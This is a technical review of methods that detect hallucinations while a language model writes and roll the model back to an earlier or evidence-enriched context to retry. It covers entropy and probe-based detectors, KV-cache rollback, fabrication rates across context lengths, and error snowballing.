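# Detecting hallucinations during long-context generation and rolling back to a safer context

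## What it means to catch an error mid-generation and go back

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write things that are false or that the document in their prompt does not support. Most remedies work before the model writes, through training or better source material, or afterwards, through a second pass over the finished answer. A smaller group of systems uses a detector to score the text as the model writes it. When a word or sentence looks unsupported, the system deletes it and returns the model to its earlier state, which is called rollback, and then makes the model write again under changed conditions.

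Catching an error and going back matters most in long texts, because an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything the model writes afterward. One false statement can make later ones more likely, an effect called snowballing.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it takes the prompt and its own output so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Greedy decoding then takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The new token joins the text and the step repeats. For a prompt x and an output of T tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

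p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* how harmful this is in program code, where one bad line can stop the whole program from running. The model can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the context. Some other designs, such as diffusion text models, avoid this problem. They start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several passes, so a later pass can revise an early word. However, each pass processes the entire sequence again, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains.

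### Rollback as an operation on the KV cache

Each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer compares a query vector with the stored keys and takes a weighted mix of the values. The model keeps the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. Attention need not use the whole cache at once. *UT-ACA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the context window at a given step as the cached entries that take part in attention.

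A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so cutting the cache after token 200 leaves exactly the cache the model had when it had read 200 tokens. *PatchKV* (2026) shows that replacing a passage in the middle of a text can change the keys and values of every later token, even where the words stay the same. Rollback therefore discards everything after the error, including sentences that were fine. If a system removed only a wrong name and kept the rest of the paragraph, the cached keys and values of later tokens would still reflect that name.

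Before the model generates a token, phrase or sentence, the system saves a snapshot or just records the current length of the cache. A detector then scores the new text. If the text passes, the model continues. If it fails, the system returns to the saved point and the model generates again. Going back takes almost no computation in an ordinary transformer. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies rollback to image captions by cropping the cache to the point before the flagged word, which requires no recomputation.

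Going back is harder in newer hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers that fold each new token into one compact state. *Tandem* (2026) gives the example of a server that has to return to token 350. It can truncate the KV cache to 350 entries, but the recurrent state already includes the later tokens, so the server needs a copy saved at that exact point. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), another caption system, therefore keeps copies of the state from the last 16 steps when it runs the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B. In all 16 trials, the 30 tokens generated after restoring a copy matched uninterrupted generation. When the model instead reprocessed the earlier text in one pass, 3 of the 16 continuations differed, because the two ways of computing the state produce small numerical differences.

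### Why the second attempt has to differ

If the system restores the state and changes nothing else, greedy decoding will loop endlessly, because the model computes the same logits and picks the same token, which the detector flags again. Sampling can break the loop only if other tokens have some probability, so a wrong token with a probability of 0.97 will still be picked again on about 97% of retries.

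Errors that persist across resampling are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and drew 15 random samples for each wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original wrong answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. Plain resampling therefore helps most with inconsistent errors, which larger models already make less often.

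So something has to change before the retry, and the simplest thing to change is the list of permitted tokens. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) describes a summarizer that records which tokens it has eliminated after a given prefix and does not propose them again. Wu and colleagues use a softer penalty and multiply the weight of the failed branch by 0.9. That may change the result when two options have similar weights, but if the weight is the token's probability, 0.97 falls only to 0.87 and the same token still ranks first.

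Bans remove a word but leave in place whatever led the model to produce it. Wang and Lai found that models reintroduced refused objects as misspellings ("banannas"), in split form ("hand bag") or in another language. Before they blocked non-English characters, the model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a refused object in Chinese in 83 of 1,004 captions. They also built a lookup table to recognize rewordings, which reduced the number of captions by the older model LLaVA-1.5-7B that contained a refused object under another name from 26 of 100 to none.

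Other systems leave the vocabulary unchanged. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) goes back one token and adds a correction to the model's internal activations before decoding again. Others give the model more evidence or a new prompt.

### Two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of length

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that the word "hallucination" has no agreed definition. Early work on text generation used it for output that was unfaithful to a source, and later work extended it to statements that are false about the world. Output that the supplied text contradicts or fails to support is a contextual hallucination, and output that is false about the world is a factual one. Output can be one without being the other. If a supplied report gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, a summary that repeats that year is a factual hallucination but not a contextual one, and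 the reverse is true of a summary that gives the right year. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that nobody should call output a hallucination without first naming the reference they are checking it against.

"Long context" is similarly ambiguous, because the input, the output, or both can be long. Zhou and colleagues tested their system on biographies of 171,000 to 400,000 tokens, from which the model had to produce fairly short summaries. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead used short questions and long answers full of names and dates, with labels that came from web searches. Their detector targets factual hallucination, and they state that it does not target contradictions of a supplied source. Good results in one setting are weak evidence about the other, and several systems in this field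 have results in only one.

### Probability, entropy and margin

The cheapest detectors read numbers that the model computes anyway. One is the probability of the chosen token. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a toy vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If each token has probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens.

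The logit margin is the gap between the raw scores of the model's first and second choices. Under the standard softmax it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the first case has a margin of about 4.6 and the second a margin of zero. Margin and entropy do not always agree. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 also give a margin of zero, but the entropy is only 0.79 because the model gives two of the options almost no probability. Zhou and colleagues warn that the margin can also be small when no fact is in doubt, because two words with nearly the same meaning may receive nearly the same score.

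How a system combines the scores of many tokens also matters. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) averages entropy over a whole reply in a conversation. An average suits a slow drift into confusion, but it can hide a single invented name. For example, twenty tokens at 0.17 and one at 1.39 average 0.23. Wu and colleagues instead take the maximum within a statement, which preserves the spike but also lets one harmless uncertain token determine the statement's score.

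### How to judge a detector

A detector scores each token or span and flags those whose scores cross a threshold. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, flags every token that scores above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound tokens or spans that the detector flags.

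All of these depend on the threshold, but AUC (also written AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.71 for entropy and 0.90 for their best trained detector. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, entropy caught 30% of the invented names, dates and similar items, and the trained detector caught 72%.

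When hallucinations are rare, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate can raise far more wrong flags than correct ones. In one set of answers in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), only 57 of 11,914 tokens were the first token of a hallucination. A detector that caught 70% of those at a 10% false-alarm rate would raise about 40 correct flags and nearly 1,200 wrong ones. This calculation is only illustrative, since Obeso and colleagues scored names and dates, not every token. AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't account for how rare the errors are. Wrong flags are a nuisance in a system that only highlights doubtful words, but in one that rolls back, each wrong flag deletes sound text.

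Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Wang and Lai measured this tradeoff on 500 images. After they removed miscounts by the benchmark's own script, LLaVA-1.5-7B had mentioned 1,232 real objects and 422 absent ones. When their system refused the riskiest 20% of mentions, 1,198 real objects and 177 absent ones remained. When it refused half, 826 real objects and 13 absent ones remained. The first setting removed more than half of the absent objects and only about 3% of the real ones. The second removed about a third of the real objects, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the captions are for.

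A model can also be confidently wrong, and no uncertainty threshold can fix that. Yang and colleagues combined entropy, margin and token probability to detect absent objects in captions, but reached an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.73 because many of the invented objects came with high confidence. Detection is also harder after the first token of an unsupported span, because the continuation looks normal once the model has made a false start. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured an AUC near 0.8 for entropy on that first token and barely above 0.5 on the tokens after it.

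### Three meanings of "safer context"

In the simplest sense, a safer context is a prefix of the same text that ends before the error began. The summarizer with the list of eliminated tokens returns to such a prefix by deleting its last token and looking for a substitute. If it finds none, it deletes the token before that too.

The safer context can also be the same prefix with more evidence added. The system returns to the point just before the doubtful token and keeps all the accepted text. Before it retries, it fetches outside documents or, as UT-ACA does, opens parts of a long input that the model was not attending to.

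The most drastic way to go back is to start again from a fresh prompt. ERGO has the model rewrite everything the user has said into a single request, gives that request to a new instance with no memory of the conversation, and continues from the new answer. This removes the model's earlier mistakes from the context. The main danger, which Khalid and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rewriting may lose details the user cared about.

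Four questions make systems as different as these comparable: what triggers the rollback, how far back it goes, what changes on the retry, and what the whole procedure costs. The two caption systems, which both return to an earlier prefix, answer them like this:

| | Yang and colleagues | Wang and Lai |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classifier trained on labelled examples reads attention patterns and confidence | The model's own answer to "Is there a … in this image?", combined with a classifier that needs no labels |
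| How far back | To the start of the flagged object's name | To the word, then the noun phrase, then the sentence, as refusals pile up |
| Change on retry | Ban on the object and its synonyms | Ban on the object's listed names, plus a lookup table for rewordings |
| Cost | 1.61 times the running time of greedy decoding | 1.07 to 1.20 times the original running time on the 500 images, plus lost real objects |

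A rollback system can look effective just because it gets extra computation for another attempt, and a model that started over with the same amount might do as well. Wu and colleagues control for this by counting every discarded token towards a fixed budget and comparing rollback with restarts that use the same number of tokens.

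## How fabrication changes with context length and spreads through an answer

Most models invent more facts as the documents in their prompt get longer. Roig (2026) made the largest measurement of this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, testing 35 models with prompts and answers totaling 172 billion tokens.

### Asking about things that are not in the documents

Roig's method, RIKER, produces business documents such as leases and staff evaluations by filling in templates from a database of invented facts. No language model writes any of the text. Because the documents are built from these facts, Roig knows the right answer to every question and can score replies without a human or AI judge.

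Some questions are probes that have no answer. They are either about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct reply is that the information is unknown or does not apply. The fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong, so it measures contextual hallucination.

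Roig used prompts of about 32,000 tokens (32K), 128K and 200K, and ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and zero means greedy decoding. Roig tested all 35 models at 32K, but only 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K, because the others do not support prompts that long. The rates below are the lowest for each model at any temperature and on any hardware. A dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

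| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06% | 9.72% | – |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67% | 53.89% | – |

At 128K, only the first five models in the table stayed under 10%. None of the models tested at 200K did, and the best was Qwen3 Next at 10.25%. However, Qwen3 Next was the only one of those five tested at 200K, so the 200K results leave out four of the strongest models at 128K.

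Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K. Four were among the weaker models: Llama 3.2 1B (47.35% to 28.33%), Granite 4.0 H Small (43.06% to 34.44%), Granite 4.0 H Micro (52.58% to 49.24%) and Llama 3.1 8B. The last three also answered fewer questions correctly overall at 128K. A lower fabrication rate does not necessarily mean that a model has become more careful, because a model that has trouble finding anything may reply "unknown" more often, which counts as correct on a probe. The other three models, GLM 4.7, Qwen3 30B and a compressed version of Qwen3 235B, were also tested at 200K, where they fabricated more than at 32K. The eight other models tested at 200K also fabricated more than at 32K, though the difference for Qwen3 4B was less than one point.

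Context length had a moderate effect on the typical model's fabrication rate, with a median increase of about 4 percentage points from 32K to 128K tokens. The best and worst models differed by 77 points at 32K, and GLM 4.5 fabricated less at 128K than any other model did at 32K.

A model can be good at finding facts and still often invent them. At a context length of 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but GLM fabricated on 3.37% of the probes and Llama on 49.50%. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature above zero, so switching to greedy decoding (temperature zero) for a second attempt is not a dependable fix.

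All 35 models have open weights, meaning anyone can download them, and Roig ran them around the end of 2025. The study has no figures for open-weight models from 2026 or for any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, including the current GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Newer models may do better or worse.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

An earlier and smaller version of the test, which Roig (2025) described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, covered 33 models. For two of them the fabrication rates compare as follows:

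| Model | Study | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Earlier | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | Later | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Earlier | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Later | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |

GLM-4.6 broke down at 200K in both studies, so the particular questions used in one of them are unlikely to be the cause. Qwen3-Next is more puzzling because between 32K and 128K it seemed to improve greatly in the earlier study but got slightly worse in the later one.

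The main reason is probably the small number of probes. The earlier 32K test had 110 questions, of which about a tenth were probes. Eleven probes run eight times give 88 answers, so a rate of 40.9% means 36 fabrications. Since every run repeated the same questions, a model that reliably failed four or five probes would reach about that rate. Roig calls the figure a likely "test measurement limitation". In a follow-up with four sets of 150 probes each, the same model fabricated on 19.9%. One table lists that follow-up under 32K, but the text gives 128K. 32K is more likely correct, because 2.64 billion input tokens over 96,000 questions is 27,500 per question, about the same as in the main 32K test.

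That still leaves a gap between 19.9% and 7.04%. The earlier study used a temperature of 0.4 throughout, whereas the later figure is the lowest across four temperatures. The later study also used different questions, and many more of them. Software may also have contributed to the gap. In the later study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.38% of probes on AMD hardware and 6.35% on Nvidia hardware at the same temperature, and Roig suspected that the cause was different versions of vLLM, the program that ran the models. The two papers do not show how much each factor contributed, but a gap this wide is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few percentage points.

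### Errors gather towards the end of long summaries

A probe needs only a short answer, so these rates do not measure what happens over a long one. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, using summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The source documents were only 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, but the longest summaries were 1,600 to 2,000 words. The researchers split each summary sentence into single facts and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each fact. They then divided every summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each.

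For Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the five averages were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. These scores are useful for comparing parts of a summary, but they don't measure the share of true sentences. A different evaluator, based on GPT-4, rated the same kind of summary 86.8% faithful. Llama's scores also fell towards the end on scientific papers and government reports, and Qwen and GPT-4o mini showed the same decline on Wikipedia. Mistral's lowest scores, however, often came at the beginning. In short summaries, the drop was about as large for a 1,000-token source as for an 8,000-token one, and it was larger in long summaries. This suggests that output length matters more here than input length.

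Summaries tend to end with minor details, which are easier to get wrong. This may partly explain the pattern, but not fully, because human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered by the end. Yang, Yoon and colleagues also found that Llama gave the last sentence of its own summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention was about equal across the three. They suggest that a model drifts from the source as it attends more to its own text, though a comparison of two models is only weak evidence of a cause.

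Of the four remedies tested, the best was to split the document into chunks, summarize each separately and merge the results. With 7,000-token sources, this raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Each partial summary starts without the model's earlier output in its context, so the improvement fits the idea that the model's own text contributes to the problem. However, chunking also shortens the input, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

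### Weak evidence from hidden states

If extra text leads a model into errors, the effect might be visible in its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token while predicting the next one. *Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Over 15 rounds, the researchers added either relevant snippets, some with subtle errors, or irrelevant ones. After each round, they checked the answer and measured how much the final hidden state and the attention pattern differed from those produced without snippets.

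Hallucination rates rose with relevant snippets in the context, from 78% to 90% for Llama3.2-1B, and reached 100% for all six models with irrelevant ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that attention eventually "locks", after which errors are hard to correct. They report a correlation of −0.66 between locking and correctability but do not explain how they measured correctability.

The data give little support for such a strong conclusion. The hallucination rates started very high, partly because the detector flagged any answer that failed even one of three checks. Hidden-state movement did not reliably accompany error. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with relevant snippets, the distance fell from 0.155 to 0.115 while the hallucination rate rose from 86% to 90%. The measure of attention change behaved almost identically in every model and ended close to its maximum of ln 2, about 0.693. The method alone would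 probably produce this, because a longer prompt spreads attention over positions that did not exist in the shorter one. The printed hallucination results for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also seem to contain a copying error, since they are the same to four decimal places in rounds 7 and 15. For now, these drift measures are a poor basis for deciding when to roll back.

### Snowballing

There is better evidence that a model's mistakes lead it to make more. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator fits two conditions, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, although such questions take several steps to work out and a model chooses its first word in a single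 step. When the first word was wrong, the model went on to defend it.

For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claims from wrong answers and tested each one this way on the model that had made it. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models usually had enough knowledge to reject these claims when the earlier wrong answer was not in their context.

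This is an argument for removing an error before the model builds on it, but rolling back is not enough on its own. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.6 and 0.9, which is roughly what a system does when it deletes the first word and samples again, both models made about as many mistakes as before. Asking them to think step by step before answering helped much more. It removed the errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, which now started from a mistake in the reasoning.

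The questions were chosen to produce this behavior, so they do not show how common it is in ordinary long answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025), which proposes sampling possible next sentences to help judge the current one, reports results on more natural text, biographies written by GPT-3. Sentences that came after a hallucinated sentence were hallucinated more often than sentences that came after a sound one, and the effect grew with distance.

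These figures show a correlation, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-3 may have lacked information about some of the people, in which case many sentences in those biographies would be wrong whether or not one error caused another. Most of the sentences (1,392 of 1,908) were hallucinated. Position could also contribute to the correlation if errors become more common late in a text for other reasons. The same pattern appeared when Llama 3.1 8B continued isolated true and false statements, most of the false ones made by swapping details between entries. Missing information is a less likely explanation there, but Llama both wrote and judged the continuations.

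The practical case for early rollback is still reasonable. Rolling back soon after an error deletes less of the sound text that follows it, and Snel and Oh's results suggest that the first token of a hallucination is the easiest to detect. But neither study tested the benefit directly by having a model continue the same long answer twice, once with a false sentence in place and once with that sentence deleted, and counting the later errors.

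### False statements that the model takes back

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and in doing so they often state something false and then correct it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that such statements can have a lasting effect through training, so deleting them may still be useful even when the model has openly corrected them.

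In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at a question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Success usually depends on the final answer alone. In one illustration, the reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, withdraws the claim and still reaches the right answer. Training then reinforces the whole text, including the false claim about Everest.

Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements from successful attempts by six open models and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. They put these questions to versions of the model saved at different points in training. For a false statement h, the memorization score is

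m(h) = (average recall of h after the training step) − (recall of h just before it)

where recall means choosing the false statement as the answer. The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for false statements that training had reinforced, and 0.17 for similar ones from questions outside the training set. In a version with "None of the above" among the options, the models chose that correct option 7.23 points less often after the training step than before it.

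Retracting a statement made almost no difference. On trivia questions, the average score was about 3.8 for retracted statements and 3.9 for the rest. These results measure changes in multiple-choice answers, not error rates in free writing, although the models also assigned the reinforced statements a higher probability when given the original question.

The effect comes from changes to the model's weights during training. The weights stay fixed while the model writes an answer, so the experiment does not show that a retracted statement harms the rest of the same answer, or that deleting it would help. During generation, the concern is that a retracted statement stays in the context, which rollback prevents. Deletion might also help with training if a developer trained a model on the cleaned-up text without the discarded tokens, but Atmakuru and Goyal did not test this.

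## Reading the model's internal activity for signs of an invented claim

To remove a false statement before the model builds on it, a system has to detect it within a few words. Obeso and colleagues built their detector to do this by reading the model's hidden states and scoring every token as the model produces it.

### From a hidden state to a probability

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer updates the token's hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers. A single number in the list rarely means much, but a weighted combination of them may track some property of the text, such as whether the current name is invented. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns one such combination. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

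pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts only w and b, so the language model's output doesn't change. Obeso and colleagues read the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The model already computes this state, so the probe adds almost no running time.

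They also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the layers below the probe. These improve detection but change the model's writing. With unrestricted adapters, Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons against the original model, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 71% to 63%. Penalizing departures from the original model's token probabilities during training removed both losses and lowered the detector's AUC by less than 0.01.

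### Labels for every name and date

To train the probe, Obeso and colleagues collected more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers, including biographies, court cases and requests for citations. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out names, dates, quantities and references in the models' answers, checked them with a search engine, and marked each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. An entity also had to be correct in context, so a real senator credited with someone else's bill would count as an error.

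Entities suit a live detector because they have a clear beginning and end, whereas a claim is often complete only at the end of a sentence. But some errors have no obvious location. For example, a sentence can falsely connect two real people, and the labels cover such cases inconsistently.

The labels are also noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the untouched entities. So some of the probe's apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels.

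Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be in the last two digits alone, and a probe that had to give "born" a high score would learn the wrong lesson. The training loss therefore combines two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label y. The first sum runs over all tokens, with a weight aᵢ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second sum runs over entities s and uses only the highest token score in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first, and by the end it has to give a high score to only one token in each invented entity.

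The tests use the same rule and score each entity by its highest-scoring token. They take each entity's boundaries from the labels, which a live system does not have. This matters for rollback because the score may cross the threshold only on the last token of a name, and the probe does not indicate where the name began.

### Better than uncertainty, mostly in long answers

On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, slightly below the LoRA version. An adapted form of semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations from just before the entity and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. On medical questions, which were not in the training data, the linear probe again reached 0.87, while semantic entropy reached 0.60.

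The probe had less of an advantage on short answers. On trivia questions, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. On the same model's long answers, token entropy had an AUC of only 0.74.

Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes on trivia questions. On long answers, however, trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, no matter how many training examples they had. A detector's score on short questions is therefore a poor guide to its value in a long document. The choice of trivia questions may partly explain the gap, because the researchers kept only those that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, while long answers contain many borderline cases.

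### Confident errors and harmless choices of wording

Uncertainty scores work less well on long text because there are many harmless ways to word it. After "The bridge", a model might continue with "opened", "was completed" or "carried its first traffic". These options raise the entropy even though no fact is in doubt. Semantic entropy reduces this problem by grouping continuations that mean the same thing.

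Grouping samples by meaning does not help detect the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. If a model has learned a wrong date from its training data, all ten samples may repeat it, in which case the semantic entropy is zero.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that token probabilities barely separated false answers from true ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, with an AUC of 0.54. Another score, based on how much hidden states varied across ten samples, had an AUC of 0.27, far worse than guessing. The hidden states varied less when the model repeated a myth than when it gave a true answer, so a system that retried the most variable answers would mostly have retried true ones.

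A probe can in principle catch confident errors, since it learns from truth labels and not from the spread of probabilities. In the same test, SAPLMA, a hidden-state probe from 2023, reached 0.75. However, a control that compared only the wording of the true and false answers reached 0.69, so much of the probe's success may also come from wording. The entity probe's AUC of 0.87 doesn't show whether it catches confident errors either, because that figure combines confident and hesitant errors.

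### What happened when a flag changed the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested one intervention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions Llama-3.3-70B attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, but correct answers also fell from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues call this tradeoff impractical for real use. The system never made a second attempt, which might have recovered some of the lost correct answers.

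*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes on Gemma 3 12B. One finds where each entity begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the entity is hallucinated. When the second probe flags an entity, the model receives it in a separate context and has to keep, retract or correct it. The system inserts this reply into the answer, and the model continues writing from there. The researchers also trained the model to give better replies, using additional probes to provide the reward.

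When the system used the best of 32 candidate replies at each flag, it produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training alone accounted for 10 of those percentage points, and repairing flagged entities accounted for 13. The remaining 35 came from putting the replies into the text, which made the model hallucinate less in what it wrote next.

This is fairly close to the missing experiment on snowballing, in which a model would continue the same answer with and without an earlier error. But the replies point out what was wrong, so they may also serve as examples of caution. The number of checkable claims per answer fell from about 64 to 59, which fits that explanation. A rollback leaves no visible correction, so it might not bring the same benefit.

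The detector also performed worse in live generation than in validation. Its AUC was 0.94 in validation, where it received the correct entity boundaries. In live generation, at a fixed threshold, 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so the system directly corrected or retracted about a third of all hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

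### Reading a source through a second model

Unlike the entity probe, a detector of contextual hallucination has to compare the text with a source, and it can use a different model from the one that wrote the text. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a source and a continuation to a separate observer model and applied a linear probe to its hidden state at the final full stop.

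With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe's reported F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. These scores are probably too optimistic, because GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences on request and the probe may have learned to recognize that model's style of invention. The probe scored 0.75 on ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact. For example, a story might establish that a man is bald and end with him going for a haircut. If half the endings are contradictions, a rule that flags every story scores 0.67, so 0.75 is only a modest improvement.

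The same study tested an older idea, Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses attention in place of hidden states. For every attention head it computes

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(own text))

where A is the average attention to the tokens in question. A classifier then looks for patterns in these ratios, on the theory that a model drifts from its source when it attends mostly to its own words. Lookback Lens came within 5 to 8 points of the probe on news but scored just 0.48 on ContraTales. Contradicting a fact does not require ignoring it, so attention may simply be the wrong signal for such errors. The test was not quite fair to the method, however, because O'Neill and colleagues measured the observer's attention and not that of the model that wrote the text.

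The researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They added positive and negative multiples of the probe's weight vector w to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B at the start of a summary. A large positive multiple raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. A large negative multiple brought it to 35%, but 84% of those summaries were repetitive. When the researchers ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest scores also went to repetitive passages. The direction may therefore partly measure how much a text repeats what came before, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. Steering along this direction would be a risky way to change the second attempt after a rollback.

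### Hallucination as a state that builds up

In long reasoning, a sentence can be sound in itself and still rest on an earlier mistake. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each sentence a step score, which estimates whether the sentence introduces an error, and a prefix score, which estimates whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong by that point.

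Both scores start from an average of the hidden states in the current sentence, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as heavily as the first. The prefix probe also receives the step score as an input. During training it pays a penalty whenever it lags behind a strong local alarm:

Δₜ = max(0, step scoreₜ − prefix scoreₜ), penalty = Σₜ Δₜ² · (step scoreₜ)²

The penalty works in only one direction, so the prefix score can stay high after a sentence that is fine on its own. The score can also fall if the model corrects its mistake.

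The step score had an AUC of 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.87 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.93 on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The prefix score, when used to judge the finished reasoning, had AUCs of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.92 on the same models. Claude 4.5 wrote the labels with information about whether the final answer was right, which may have biased its labels for individual steps.

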